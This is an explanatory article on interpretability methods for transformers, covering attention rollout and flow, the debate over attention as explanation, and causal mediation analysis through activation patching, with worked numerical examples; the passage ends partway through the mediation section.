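# Tracing information through transformers with attention flow, causal mediation and causal abstraction

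## How a transformer moves information, and why attention weights do not show it

A transformer is a neural network that reads text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how well it would continue that text. The design dates from 2017, and GPT, Gemini and Claude all use versions of it. Anyone with full access to such a model can record every number it computes, but most of those numbers have no obvious meaning. To explain an answer, researchers need a way to find out which parts of the input reached the output, by what route, and whether the answer depended on them.

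For several years, researchers usually traced information through a transformer by looking at its attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position in the text draws on each other position. The network computes these weights anyway, and they are easy to read as a heatmap over a sentence, but they turned out to be a poor guide to how information moves. Researchers have tried to do better with three families of methods. Attention rollout and attention flow combine the weights of successive layers. Causal mediation analysis changes an internal state and measures the effect on the output. Causal abstraction tests whether the internal states play the roles of variables in a simpler algorithm. All three start from the same few operations inside the network.

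### From a phrase to a next word

A competent model should continue the phrase "The key to the cabinets" with "is", not "are", because the subject, "key", is singular, even though the nearest noun is plural. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) used this phrase in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* because it is clear in advance which word ought to matter.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes. Here each word can count as one token, though longer or rarer words are often split into several. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector also comes to include information about the token's position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this starting vector to a definition that ignores context. At this point the vector at "cabinets" contains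 no information about "key".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. At every position $i$, a head multiplies the current vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

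$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The result $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$:

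$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

At the last position, "cabinets", a head that helps with verb agreement might attend strongly to "key" and copy across a vector that marks the subject as singular. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two operations are separable. A heatmap of attention weights shows where the head attends but not what it copies.

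The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither heads nor MLPs overwrite the vector they read. They add to it:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}_i + \text{MLP}_i$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales each component's input.) After any layer, the vector at a position is the starting vector plus every update so far. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally states, the residual stream is therefore the only channel that carries information between components across layers and positions.

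After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. In the example, the relevant number is the logit difference, which is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head and MLP at the last position and one for the starting vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

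### What a heatmap leaves out

Suppose a heatmap for a head in layer 5 shows a weight of 0.6 from "cabinets" to "key". Inferring from this weight that the model chose "is" because of "key" can fail in three separate ways.

By layer 5, the vector at the position of "key" also contains information that heads in the first four layers added from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each internal vector of BERT, a Google language model. The median share that a token contributed to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and kept falling with depth, although the token usually remained the largest single contributor. An attention weight in a late layer therefore links two vectors that each mix information from several tokens, so the heatmap's single-token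 labels are misleading.

The weight also says nothing about the size of what the head copies. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The general bound, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives from the triangle inequality, is

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

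so a head that puts nearly all its weight on tiny vectors adds nearly nothing to the residual stream. This happens all the time in practice. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when there is nothing useful to copy, and the surplus has to go somewhere. In BERT much of it goes to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors on 992 Wikipedia extracts, taking the value vector after the output matrix. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the large weights fell mostly on short vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. In language models of the GPT type the surplus tends to collect on the very first position, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace this to the structure of causal attention,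 whatever the word there happens to be. A bright column over "The" in our phrase would probably mean very little.

It is slightly too strong to say that such positions contribute nothing. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) treats their small contribution as a constant offset that every token receives, and reports that turning head outputs towards this offset improved performance. Small vectors can therefore still have some effect, though not the one a heatmap suggests.

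The residual connection, the "$x_i +$" in the update equation, carries information forward without attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream unless a later component removes it. Suppose a head in layer 2 copies the information that "key" is singular to the last position. Every head from layer 3 upwards could then give "key" a weight of zero, and the choice of "is" would still depend on "key". A token's starting vector can even travel directly along the stream to the unembedding without passing through any head. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this direct path helps to capture simple word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

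Abnar and Zuidema measured how poorly raw attention weights reflect each token's importance in this kind of sentence. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with these importance scores. The correlation was 0.10 in the second layer, slightly below zero in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. It also varied widely between sentences, and was high for some and negative for others. Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout and flow to address this problem.

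### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument over attention weights was about LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running state. Before transformers became dominant, researchers often added a single attention layer to an LSTM. Papers then presented the weights as an explanation of the model's output, such as why it classified a film review as positive.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain predictions, using eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. They reasoned that weights which explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance. The weights mostly correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out, although those two measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace also held that an explanation should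 be nearly unique. To test this, they shuffled the trained weights at random, and then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily, and concluded that the original weights could not be singled out as the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. Also, a two-way classifier reduces each film review, which averages 179 tokens in the data, to one number, so many weightings will give the same output. In their view, attention offers an explanation, but not necessarily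 the only one.

They backed this up with experiments:

- **Equal weights.** They froze the attention layer so that every token counted the same. On a set of news articles the F1 score, an accuracy measure that tops out at 1, went from 0.964 to 0.960. Their verdict on such datasets was that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Different random seeds.** They retrained the same model eight times. On one medical dataset the weights for negative cases varied a good deal between runs, which makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
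- **Borrowed weights.** They fed the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the task of spotting diabetes in hospital notes, it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole new models to match the original's predictions with different attention, by minimising $\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$. The first term is the gap between the two models' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off.

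The adversary matched the original model's accuracy on film reviews, while its attention diverged from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. They added that adversarial weights were poor guides for the word-by-word network on three of the four datasets. This shows that trained weights pick out useful words, but not that the original model's prediction depended on those words, which was the question in dispute.

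Brunner and colleagues extended the uniqueness question to transformers. They proved that, with the value vectors held fixed, the changes to one position's weights that leave the head's output unchanged form a space of at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $d_v$ is the number of entries in each value vector. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so this space has at least 63 dimensions for a 128-token text, but the proof guarantees none for a five-word text. The objection about detached weights also applies here, since the proof does not show that a trained model's queries and keys would ever produce the alternative weights.

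Part of the disagreement was over what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and a faithful one describes what the model did. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought heatmaps might well be plausible explanations, but said that the main question, whether high weights on certain words lead the model to its prediction, was still largely unanswered. Five years later, Ferrando and colleagues described raw attention weights as generally considered unfaithful. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation. It checks the scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes.

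### Reading a run and changing it

Deleting a sentence is an intervention, so it gives a different kind of evidence from the heatmap. Reading an attention weight doesn't change the model's run. According to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, observation shows what a model represents, but it takes intervention to show what the model uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond uses the word. They rely on the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y.

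Choosing the change is hard because deleting words leaves odd text behind, and setting an internal vector to zero or adding noise to it can push the network into states that it never reaches in ordinary use. A common solution is to use a pair of inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input differs just enough that the behaviour goes away. In our example, the clean input is "The key to the cabinets", which should be followed by "is", and the corrupted input is "The keys to the cabinets", which should be followed by "are". The two inputs match position by position except for the number of the subject.

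In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both inputs and stores the internal states. They then run the corrupted input again, but replace one state, such as the vector at the second word after layer 2, with its value from the clean run, and let the network compute everything downstream as usual. If the logit difference moves back towards "is", that state was enough, in this context, to bring back the singular verb. If the logit difference does not change, the information was somewhere else. The researcher can also patch a state from the corrupted run into the clean one. Either way, the result depends on the pair of inputs. Comparing "key" with "keys" tests how the model handles number, but not why it expects a verb at all.

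Researchers use the three families of methods to answer different questions about the same phrase. Rollout and flow estimate where information could have travelled, measured here by how strongly the attention weights of all the layers together connect the last position to "key". Causal mediation tests what changes the output when replaced, and by how much. Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm, such as "find the subject, store its number, choose the verb to match", and tests whether the network's internal states carry out that algorithm, with some part of them representing the stored number.

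## Combining attention across layers: rollout and flow

An attention weight in a late layer links two vectors that each mix several tokens, so it does not link two words. Attention in the earlier layers did the mixing between positions, and those weights are available too. If each layer's weights give the proportions in which it mixed the vectors below, then combining the layers in order should give each input token's share of a late vector. On this view, heatmaps failed because people read them one layer at a time, and attention becomes informative when traced back to the input.

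Abnar and Zuidema turned this idea into two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the attention weights from one ordinary run of the model, without gradients or altered inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, counts rollout as one of two standard methods for transformers.

### One matrix per layer

Abnar and Zuidema start from the update equation for the residual stream and simplify it until only attention weights remain. They drop the MLP. They average the heads of a layer, which gives a single matrix $W$ whose entry $w_{ij}$ is the mean attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. They also treat a head as if it copied the whole vector $x_j$, when it really copies $x_j$ multiplied by the value and output matrices. This leaves

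$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad X^{\text{new}} = (I + W)\,X$$

The identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, stands for the residual connection. Each row of $W$ sums to 1, so each row of $I + W$ sums to 2, and dividing by 2 turns the rows back into proportions:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Each position therefore keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from wherever the heads attend. This even split comes from averaging the heads rather than from measurement, whereas the network adds them. If eight heads were added instead, the same steps would give attention 8/9 of the weight and the residual connection 1/9. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, stress that the matrix leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalisation steps and the MLPs. They use rollout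 only to describe how attention spreads, and found that this pattern depended less on the starting position as depth increased in their models.

### Rollout multiplies along paths

A path from a position in the top layer down to an input token passes through one position in each layer between. Rollout gives each path a weight, the product of the entries of $A$ along it, and then adds up the weights of all the paths that end at the same token. Matrix multiplication does exactly this, so for a model with $L$ layers

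$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each row of $R$ sums to 1, and its entries are the input tokens' shares of one final vector. To study a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's matrix by the rollout of all the layers below it. They pool the heads in those lower layers because the MLPs mix what the heads contribute.

Take a model with two tokens and two layers, whose adjusted matrices are

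$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows stand for the position that receives and columns for the position it draws on. The second position at the top draws 0.5 from each of the two middle positions, and four paths lead from it to the input:

| Path from the second top position | Weights | Product | Smallest weight |
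|---|---|---|---|
| through middle position 1 to token 1 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| through middle position 2 to token 1 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| through middle position 1 to token 2 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| through middle position 2 to token 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Adding the products gives 0.6 for token 1 and 0.4 for token 2.

### Flow treats weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A maximum flow algorithm finds the largest amount that can run from the chosen top position to one input token. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and every position in between must pass on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the last column of the table lists the smallest weight.

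In the example, the two paths to token 1 carry 0.5 and 0.4, so the flow to token 1 is 0.9. The flow to token 2 is 0.2 plus 0.5, or 0.7. We can add these amounts because the two paths to each token share no edge. In a deeper network, paths overlap, and the algorithm must divide the shared capacity between them.

The two flows add up to 1.6, although only 1.0 can leave the top position, because Abnar and Zuidema compute each token's flow separately, as if it had the whole network to itself. A flow of 0.9 is therefore an upper limit, not a share. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it as "how much could be routed rather than how much arrives", and adds that capacities can't be negative, while the contributions that components make to an output can. Abnar and Zuidema draw a similar contrast between rollout, which passes information on in exactly the proportions set by the weights, and flow,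 which uses as much of each capacity as it can. They thought this looser use of the weights might be an advantage, given how many simplifications lie behind them.

Flow takes far more computation than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as $O(d\,n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 n^4)$ for flow. (The figure for rollout fits a single output position; ordinary matrix multiplication for all positions takes $n$ times as long.) For 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 12 million steps for rollout and 144 trillion for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason, and *AtMan* (2023) called it too computationally demanding for large language models. Faster algorithms now exist, but in *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), Azarkhalili and Libbrecht still needed 2.3 seconds for flow on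 a ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout.

### The verb-agreement experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tried both methods on the six-layer verb-agreement model whose late attention weights had tracked importance poorly. The model has eight heads per layer and is an encoder, so every position can attend to every other, including later ones. It predicts the verb's number from an extra token called CLS and is right 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they ranked the input tokens by their scores for CLS and compared the ranking with two other measures of importance, blank-out (their test of replacing words with an "unknown" token) and the gradient of the output with respect to each input token.

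| Scores at the last layer | Rank correlation with blank-out | Rank correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The blank-out correlation also varied less from sentence to sentence for rollout and flow, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.39 for raw attention. Flow's mean correlation had already reached 0.70 by the third layer, where rollout's was 0.51.

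This is the best-known evidence for the two methods, and it shows that tracing attention back to the input improves the correlations for late layers. It is less clear that either method beats simply using the raw weights from the first layer. Those weights had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients, about as good as rollout at the top layer. Flow did modestly better, but only on gradients. The two methods' advantage over raw attention in the last layer also nearly disappeared on a larger model, a compact version of BERT. On 100 sentences from a sentiment task, that model's last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

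Individual sentences also give mixed evidence. The model got the verb wrong after "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for some plural noun. Both methods gave a high score to that noun, which is not the subject of the missing verb. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this explains the mistake, and they may well be right. But the model got the verb right after "the article on NNP large systems", where both methods also scored the distracting "systems" highly along with "article". A high score on the wrong noun is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't establish why the model made a mistake.

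More recently, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested rollout on image recognition in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens, to recognise defects on silicon wafers. They then erased pixels from most to least important and tracked the model's confidence in its answer, which drops early if the ranking is good. Average confidence over the whole process was 0.211 with rollout. It was between 0.432 and 0.525 for three other types of image model, which they explained with a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM. RISE, a method that ignores the model's internals and covers random parts of the image, scored about 0.1 on all four models. This suggests that the gap came from the explanation methods rather than the models, but also that rollout was far from the best method available. The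 order of the four models reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, so rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM may depend on how pixels are erased.

Indirect attention can also carry useful information within a single layer. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) repeatedly multiplies one attention matrix by itself, whereas rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers. The resulting scores were state-of-the-art for outlining objects in images without training for that task.

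### The trouble with decoders

Abnar and Zuidema warned that all their experiments used encoders. GPT-type models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Early tokens receive more attention because more positions can attend to them, and this biases both rollout and flow toward those tokens.

The effect appears even when every position in a decoder spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. With three tokens and two layers, rollout from the last position gives the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. For this reason, Abnar and Zuidema advised normalising the weights by the number of positions each position can attend to before applying either method to a decoder.

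In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) corrected flow by dividing it by a factor chosen so that every token gets the same score when all the attention weights are equal. On GPT-2, with the prompt "My name is John, my profession is", the corrected flow shifted strongly towards "profession" as the model produced "doctor". The first token still usually had the largest flow, whatever the text. The correction removes the advantage that comes from position alone, but not the attention that trained models concentrate on the first token as a sink.

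*AtMan* adapted rollout to a generative model and tested how well it found the passage that answers a question. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures how the output changes. On images, rollout placed most of the attention on the last two patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the causal mask.

A different construction has worked better on a decoder. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, wanted to know which tokens in a model's written-out reasoning matter for its final answer. They average the attention weights over layers and heads into one graph, in which each token passes influence to later tokens. They then compute how much of the influence of token $i$ can still reach the answer:

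$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} w_{ki}\,h(k)$$

Here $w_{ki}$ is the averaged weight from the later token $k$ back to $i$, and $h$ is 1 at the answer. Multiplying each weight by $h(k)/h(i)$ makes the outgoing weights of every token sum to 1 and removes paths that never reach the answer. This is closer to rollout than to maximum flow, because influence divides in fixed proportions.

They tested the scores on school maths problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model. When they blocked attention to the 20% of tokens with the highest flow and let the model regenerate its solution, the answer changed in 45.9% of cases. Blocking a random 20% changed it in 29.5%, and blocking the lowest-flow 20% changed it in 14.9%. These interventions are evidence that attention, traced towards an output, can be used to identify tokens that matter. But the experiment did not include tokens ranked by raw attention,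 so it doesn't show how much of the success is due to the tracing. Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names.

The least encouraging result comes from translation. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) used attention flow to find out why models sometimes drop a "not". They computed the flow from the part of the model that produces the translation back to the negation word in the source sentence. Average flows ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, whether or not the word was left out of the translation. From English to Chinese, the last-layer figures were 0.77 for words translated correctly and 0.78 for words left out. Tang and colleagues concluded that the information had arrived and that the error had another cause. That may be right, but maximum flow is an upper bound, so it can be high even when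 little information has arrived.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff fairly among players. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group $S$ earns without the others. If the players join one at a time, each adds something to the payoff, and a player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all $n!$ possible orders:

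$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i^R \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $R$. The values add up to the full payoff. A player who never adds anything gets zero, two players who always add the same amount get the same value, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. No other rule has all these properties, which makes the Shapley value attractive as an explanation. It also avoids the uniqueness problem of attention weights, since each payoff function has only one set of Shapley values.

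Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the tokens in one layer as the players and the total flow through a group of tokens as the group's payoff. In their proof, blocking token $i$ removes its outflow $f_i$ from the total and doesn't change the other tokens' outflow, because the flow is "only calculated once", on the full graph. Token $i$ therefore adds $f_i$ to every group it joins, so its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders of joining, is also $f_i$.

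But this proof would work for any token scores, even random ones, because defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores makes each score a Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values, but for those they apply a stricter rule, under which the attention paid to a missing token goes to the remaining ones. If they computed rollout once and added up the scores, as they do for flow, the rollout scores would be Shapley values too.

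A more meaningful game would recompute the maximum flow for each group. Metzger and colleagues point out that the proof then fails, because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. In the two-layer example, token 1 alone allows a flow of 0.9, token 2 alone allows 0.7, and both together allow only 1.0. Token 1 thus adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.6. Token 2's is 0.4, and neither value matches the token's separate flow. The values do equal the rollout scores, but only by coincidence. If the top position drew 0.3 and 0.7 from the middle positions, token 1 would score 0.52 under rollout and 0.45 in this game. For their own method, Metzger and colleagues went back to separate flows and defined the payoff as their sum, which they acknowledge makes the flows Shapley values "trivially".

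So we can conclude very little about the model itself from the theorem. A token with zero flow adds nothing to the total flow, but removing it could still change the model's answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that their payoff does not measure whether the prediction is correct. They take it to reflect the model's confidence, but they report no experiment to support this.

### Generalized attention flow

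Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found another problem with the proof. A token's outflow may not be unique. This doesn't affect Abnar and Zuidema's separate flows, because the size of a maximum flow is unique. But when all the tokens share one joint flow, there can be many ways to route it, and a token's outflow can depend on the routing.

In the two-layer example, a joint maximum flow sends 0.5 from the top position to each middle position. Middle position 1 can pass at most 0.2 to token 2, so it must send between 0.3 and 0.5 to token 1. Middle position 2 can send token 1 anything from 0 to 0.4. Token 1 can therefore receive any amount from 0.3 to 0.9, with token 2 receiving the rest of the 1.0 total. Which of these solutions a program returns depends on details of its algorithm that are unrelated to the model. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht checked this by building the same network twice, the second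 time with every edge reversed. The total flow matched, but the individual flows differed for every number of tokens and layers they tried.

They repair this with a barrier method, a standard tool from optimisation. Instead of maximising the total flow $F$ alone, they minimise

$$-F \;-\; \mu \sum_{e} \Big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\Big]$$

where $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms grow without limit in the negative direction as an edge becomes empty or full, so the solution stays away from both extremes. The function is strictly convex, which guarantees a single solution, and as $\mu$ shrinks the total approaches the true maximum. If one applies the barrier to the attention edges of the example, the answer settles at 0.6 for token 1 and 0.4 for token 2, in the middle of the range.

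Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. The scores are now well defined, but the proof is as vacuous as the original proof because it also computes the flow once and adds up the outflows.

The more useful part of their method, generalized attention flow, is how it changes the capacities. Besides plain attention weights (AF), they try the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight (GF) and the product of weight and gradient (AGF), setting negative values to zero and averaging over heads. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a weight, so GF and AGF include information about the output that attention weights lack.

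They compared the three versions with eleven other methods on BERT models trained to classify texts. For each method, they masked the top-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the model's original answer. A larger drop means the method found tokens that mattered more.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
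| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Plain flow (AF) | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Gradient flow (GF) | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Attention × gradient flow (AGF) | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

AGF came first on four of the five datasets, all but Yelp. Its lead over the next-best method was large only on the IMDB film reviews, and it was tiny on Amazon and AG News. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suspect that slang and typing errors explain the Yelp result, but they did not test this.

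In the upper rows, rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. Plain flow beat raw attention on four, by between 0.015 and 0.051, but on every dataset some method outside the attention-only group clearly beat it. Most of the improvement from AF to AGF must come from the gradients, since the flow computation is the same in both. Maximum flow also seems to help, because AGF beat AttGrads, an earlier method based on attention gradients, on all five datasets.

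## Causal mediation: how much of an effect passes through a component

Gradients improved attention flow because they measure how the output would respond to a small change. Causal mediation analysis uses activation patching to make an actual change, then measures the response. The value vectors, MLPs and normalisation steps, which rollout leaves out, affect this response as they do in any other run.

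The method comes from medical statistics, and its definitions are easiest to follow there.

### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or make the drug stronger or weaker. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between giving it and withholding it, while patients take aspirin as they please. Aspirin is a mediator because part of this effect may pass through it.

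To find the direct effect, we have to keep the drug from changing how much aspirin people take. We could give every patient the same dose of aspirin, which gives what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. Or we could hold each patient to the amount they would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it didn't cause headaches needs the natural direct effect, since people would still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons.

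The indirect effect is harder to define, because holding a variable constant cannot stop the drug from acting directly on the disease. Pearl solves this by withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, which the patient doesn't take when untreated. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers only with the drug, so direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, although Pearl shows that they do in linear models.

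*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits the definition of the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect. Its example is the part of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks that does not pass through high blood pressure.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period on the drug and another off it, cannot separate these effects without special assumptions. The trial shows how a patient fares with the drug and the aspirin that goes with it, and how they fare with neither, but not how they would fare with the drug and their untreated dose of aspirin. Much of Pearl's paper is about the assumptions that would let researchers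 estimate this missing outcome.

### Running the same sentence again

The missing outcome is easy to produce in a neural network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treat a sentence as the patient, an edit to the sentence as the drug, and an internal component as the aspirin. The network's weights stay fixed, so the same sentence can be run repeatedly without one run affecting the next. Activation patching then produces the combination that cannot be observed in a patient, by running one version of the sentence with the component's activation taken from the other. Unmeasured causes cannot confound the comparison, although an average effect still depends on which sentences the researcher chose.

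This is a strong argument for measuring information flow with interventions. Vig and colleagues point out that a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a property from an internal vector, can succeed even if the network never uses that property. Attention flow has a similar weakness. In the translation study by Tang and colleagues, it was about as high for negations that the model dropped as for those it translated. Patching the state at the negation word would test whether the translation depended on that state. The sign of the effect could also distinguish components that push towards an answer from those that push against it.

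*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), traces the underlying idea to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, one event depends causally on another if the first would happen with the second but not without it. An earlier version of the survey also says that gradients do not meet this standard, since they only approximate the effect of a replacement.

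### Four runs and four effects

Let $a$ be the clean input "The key to the cabinets" and $a'$ the corrupted input with "keys". Let $M(a)$ be the value of some component $M$ on the clean input. Then $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output when the model runs on the corrupted input with that component set to its clean value. The output here is the logit difference between "is" and "are". Two inputs and two component values make four possible runs, and for some attention head the results might be:

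| | Head at its corrupted value | Head at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | −3 | −1 |
| Clean input | 2 | 3 |

The effects are differences between these runs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a')) = 3 - (-3) = 6\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a')) = 2 - (-3) = 5\\
\text{denoising effect} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a')) = -1 - (-3) = 2\\
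\text{noising effect} &= Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) = 3 - 2 = 1
\end{aligned}
$$

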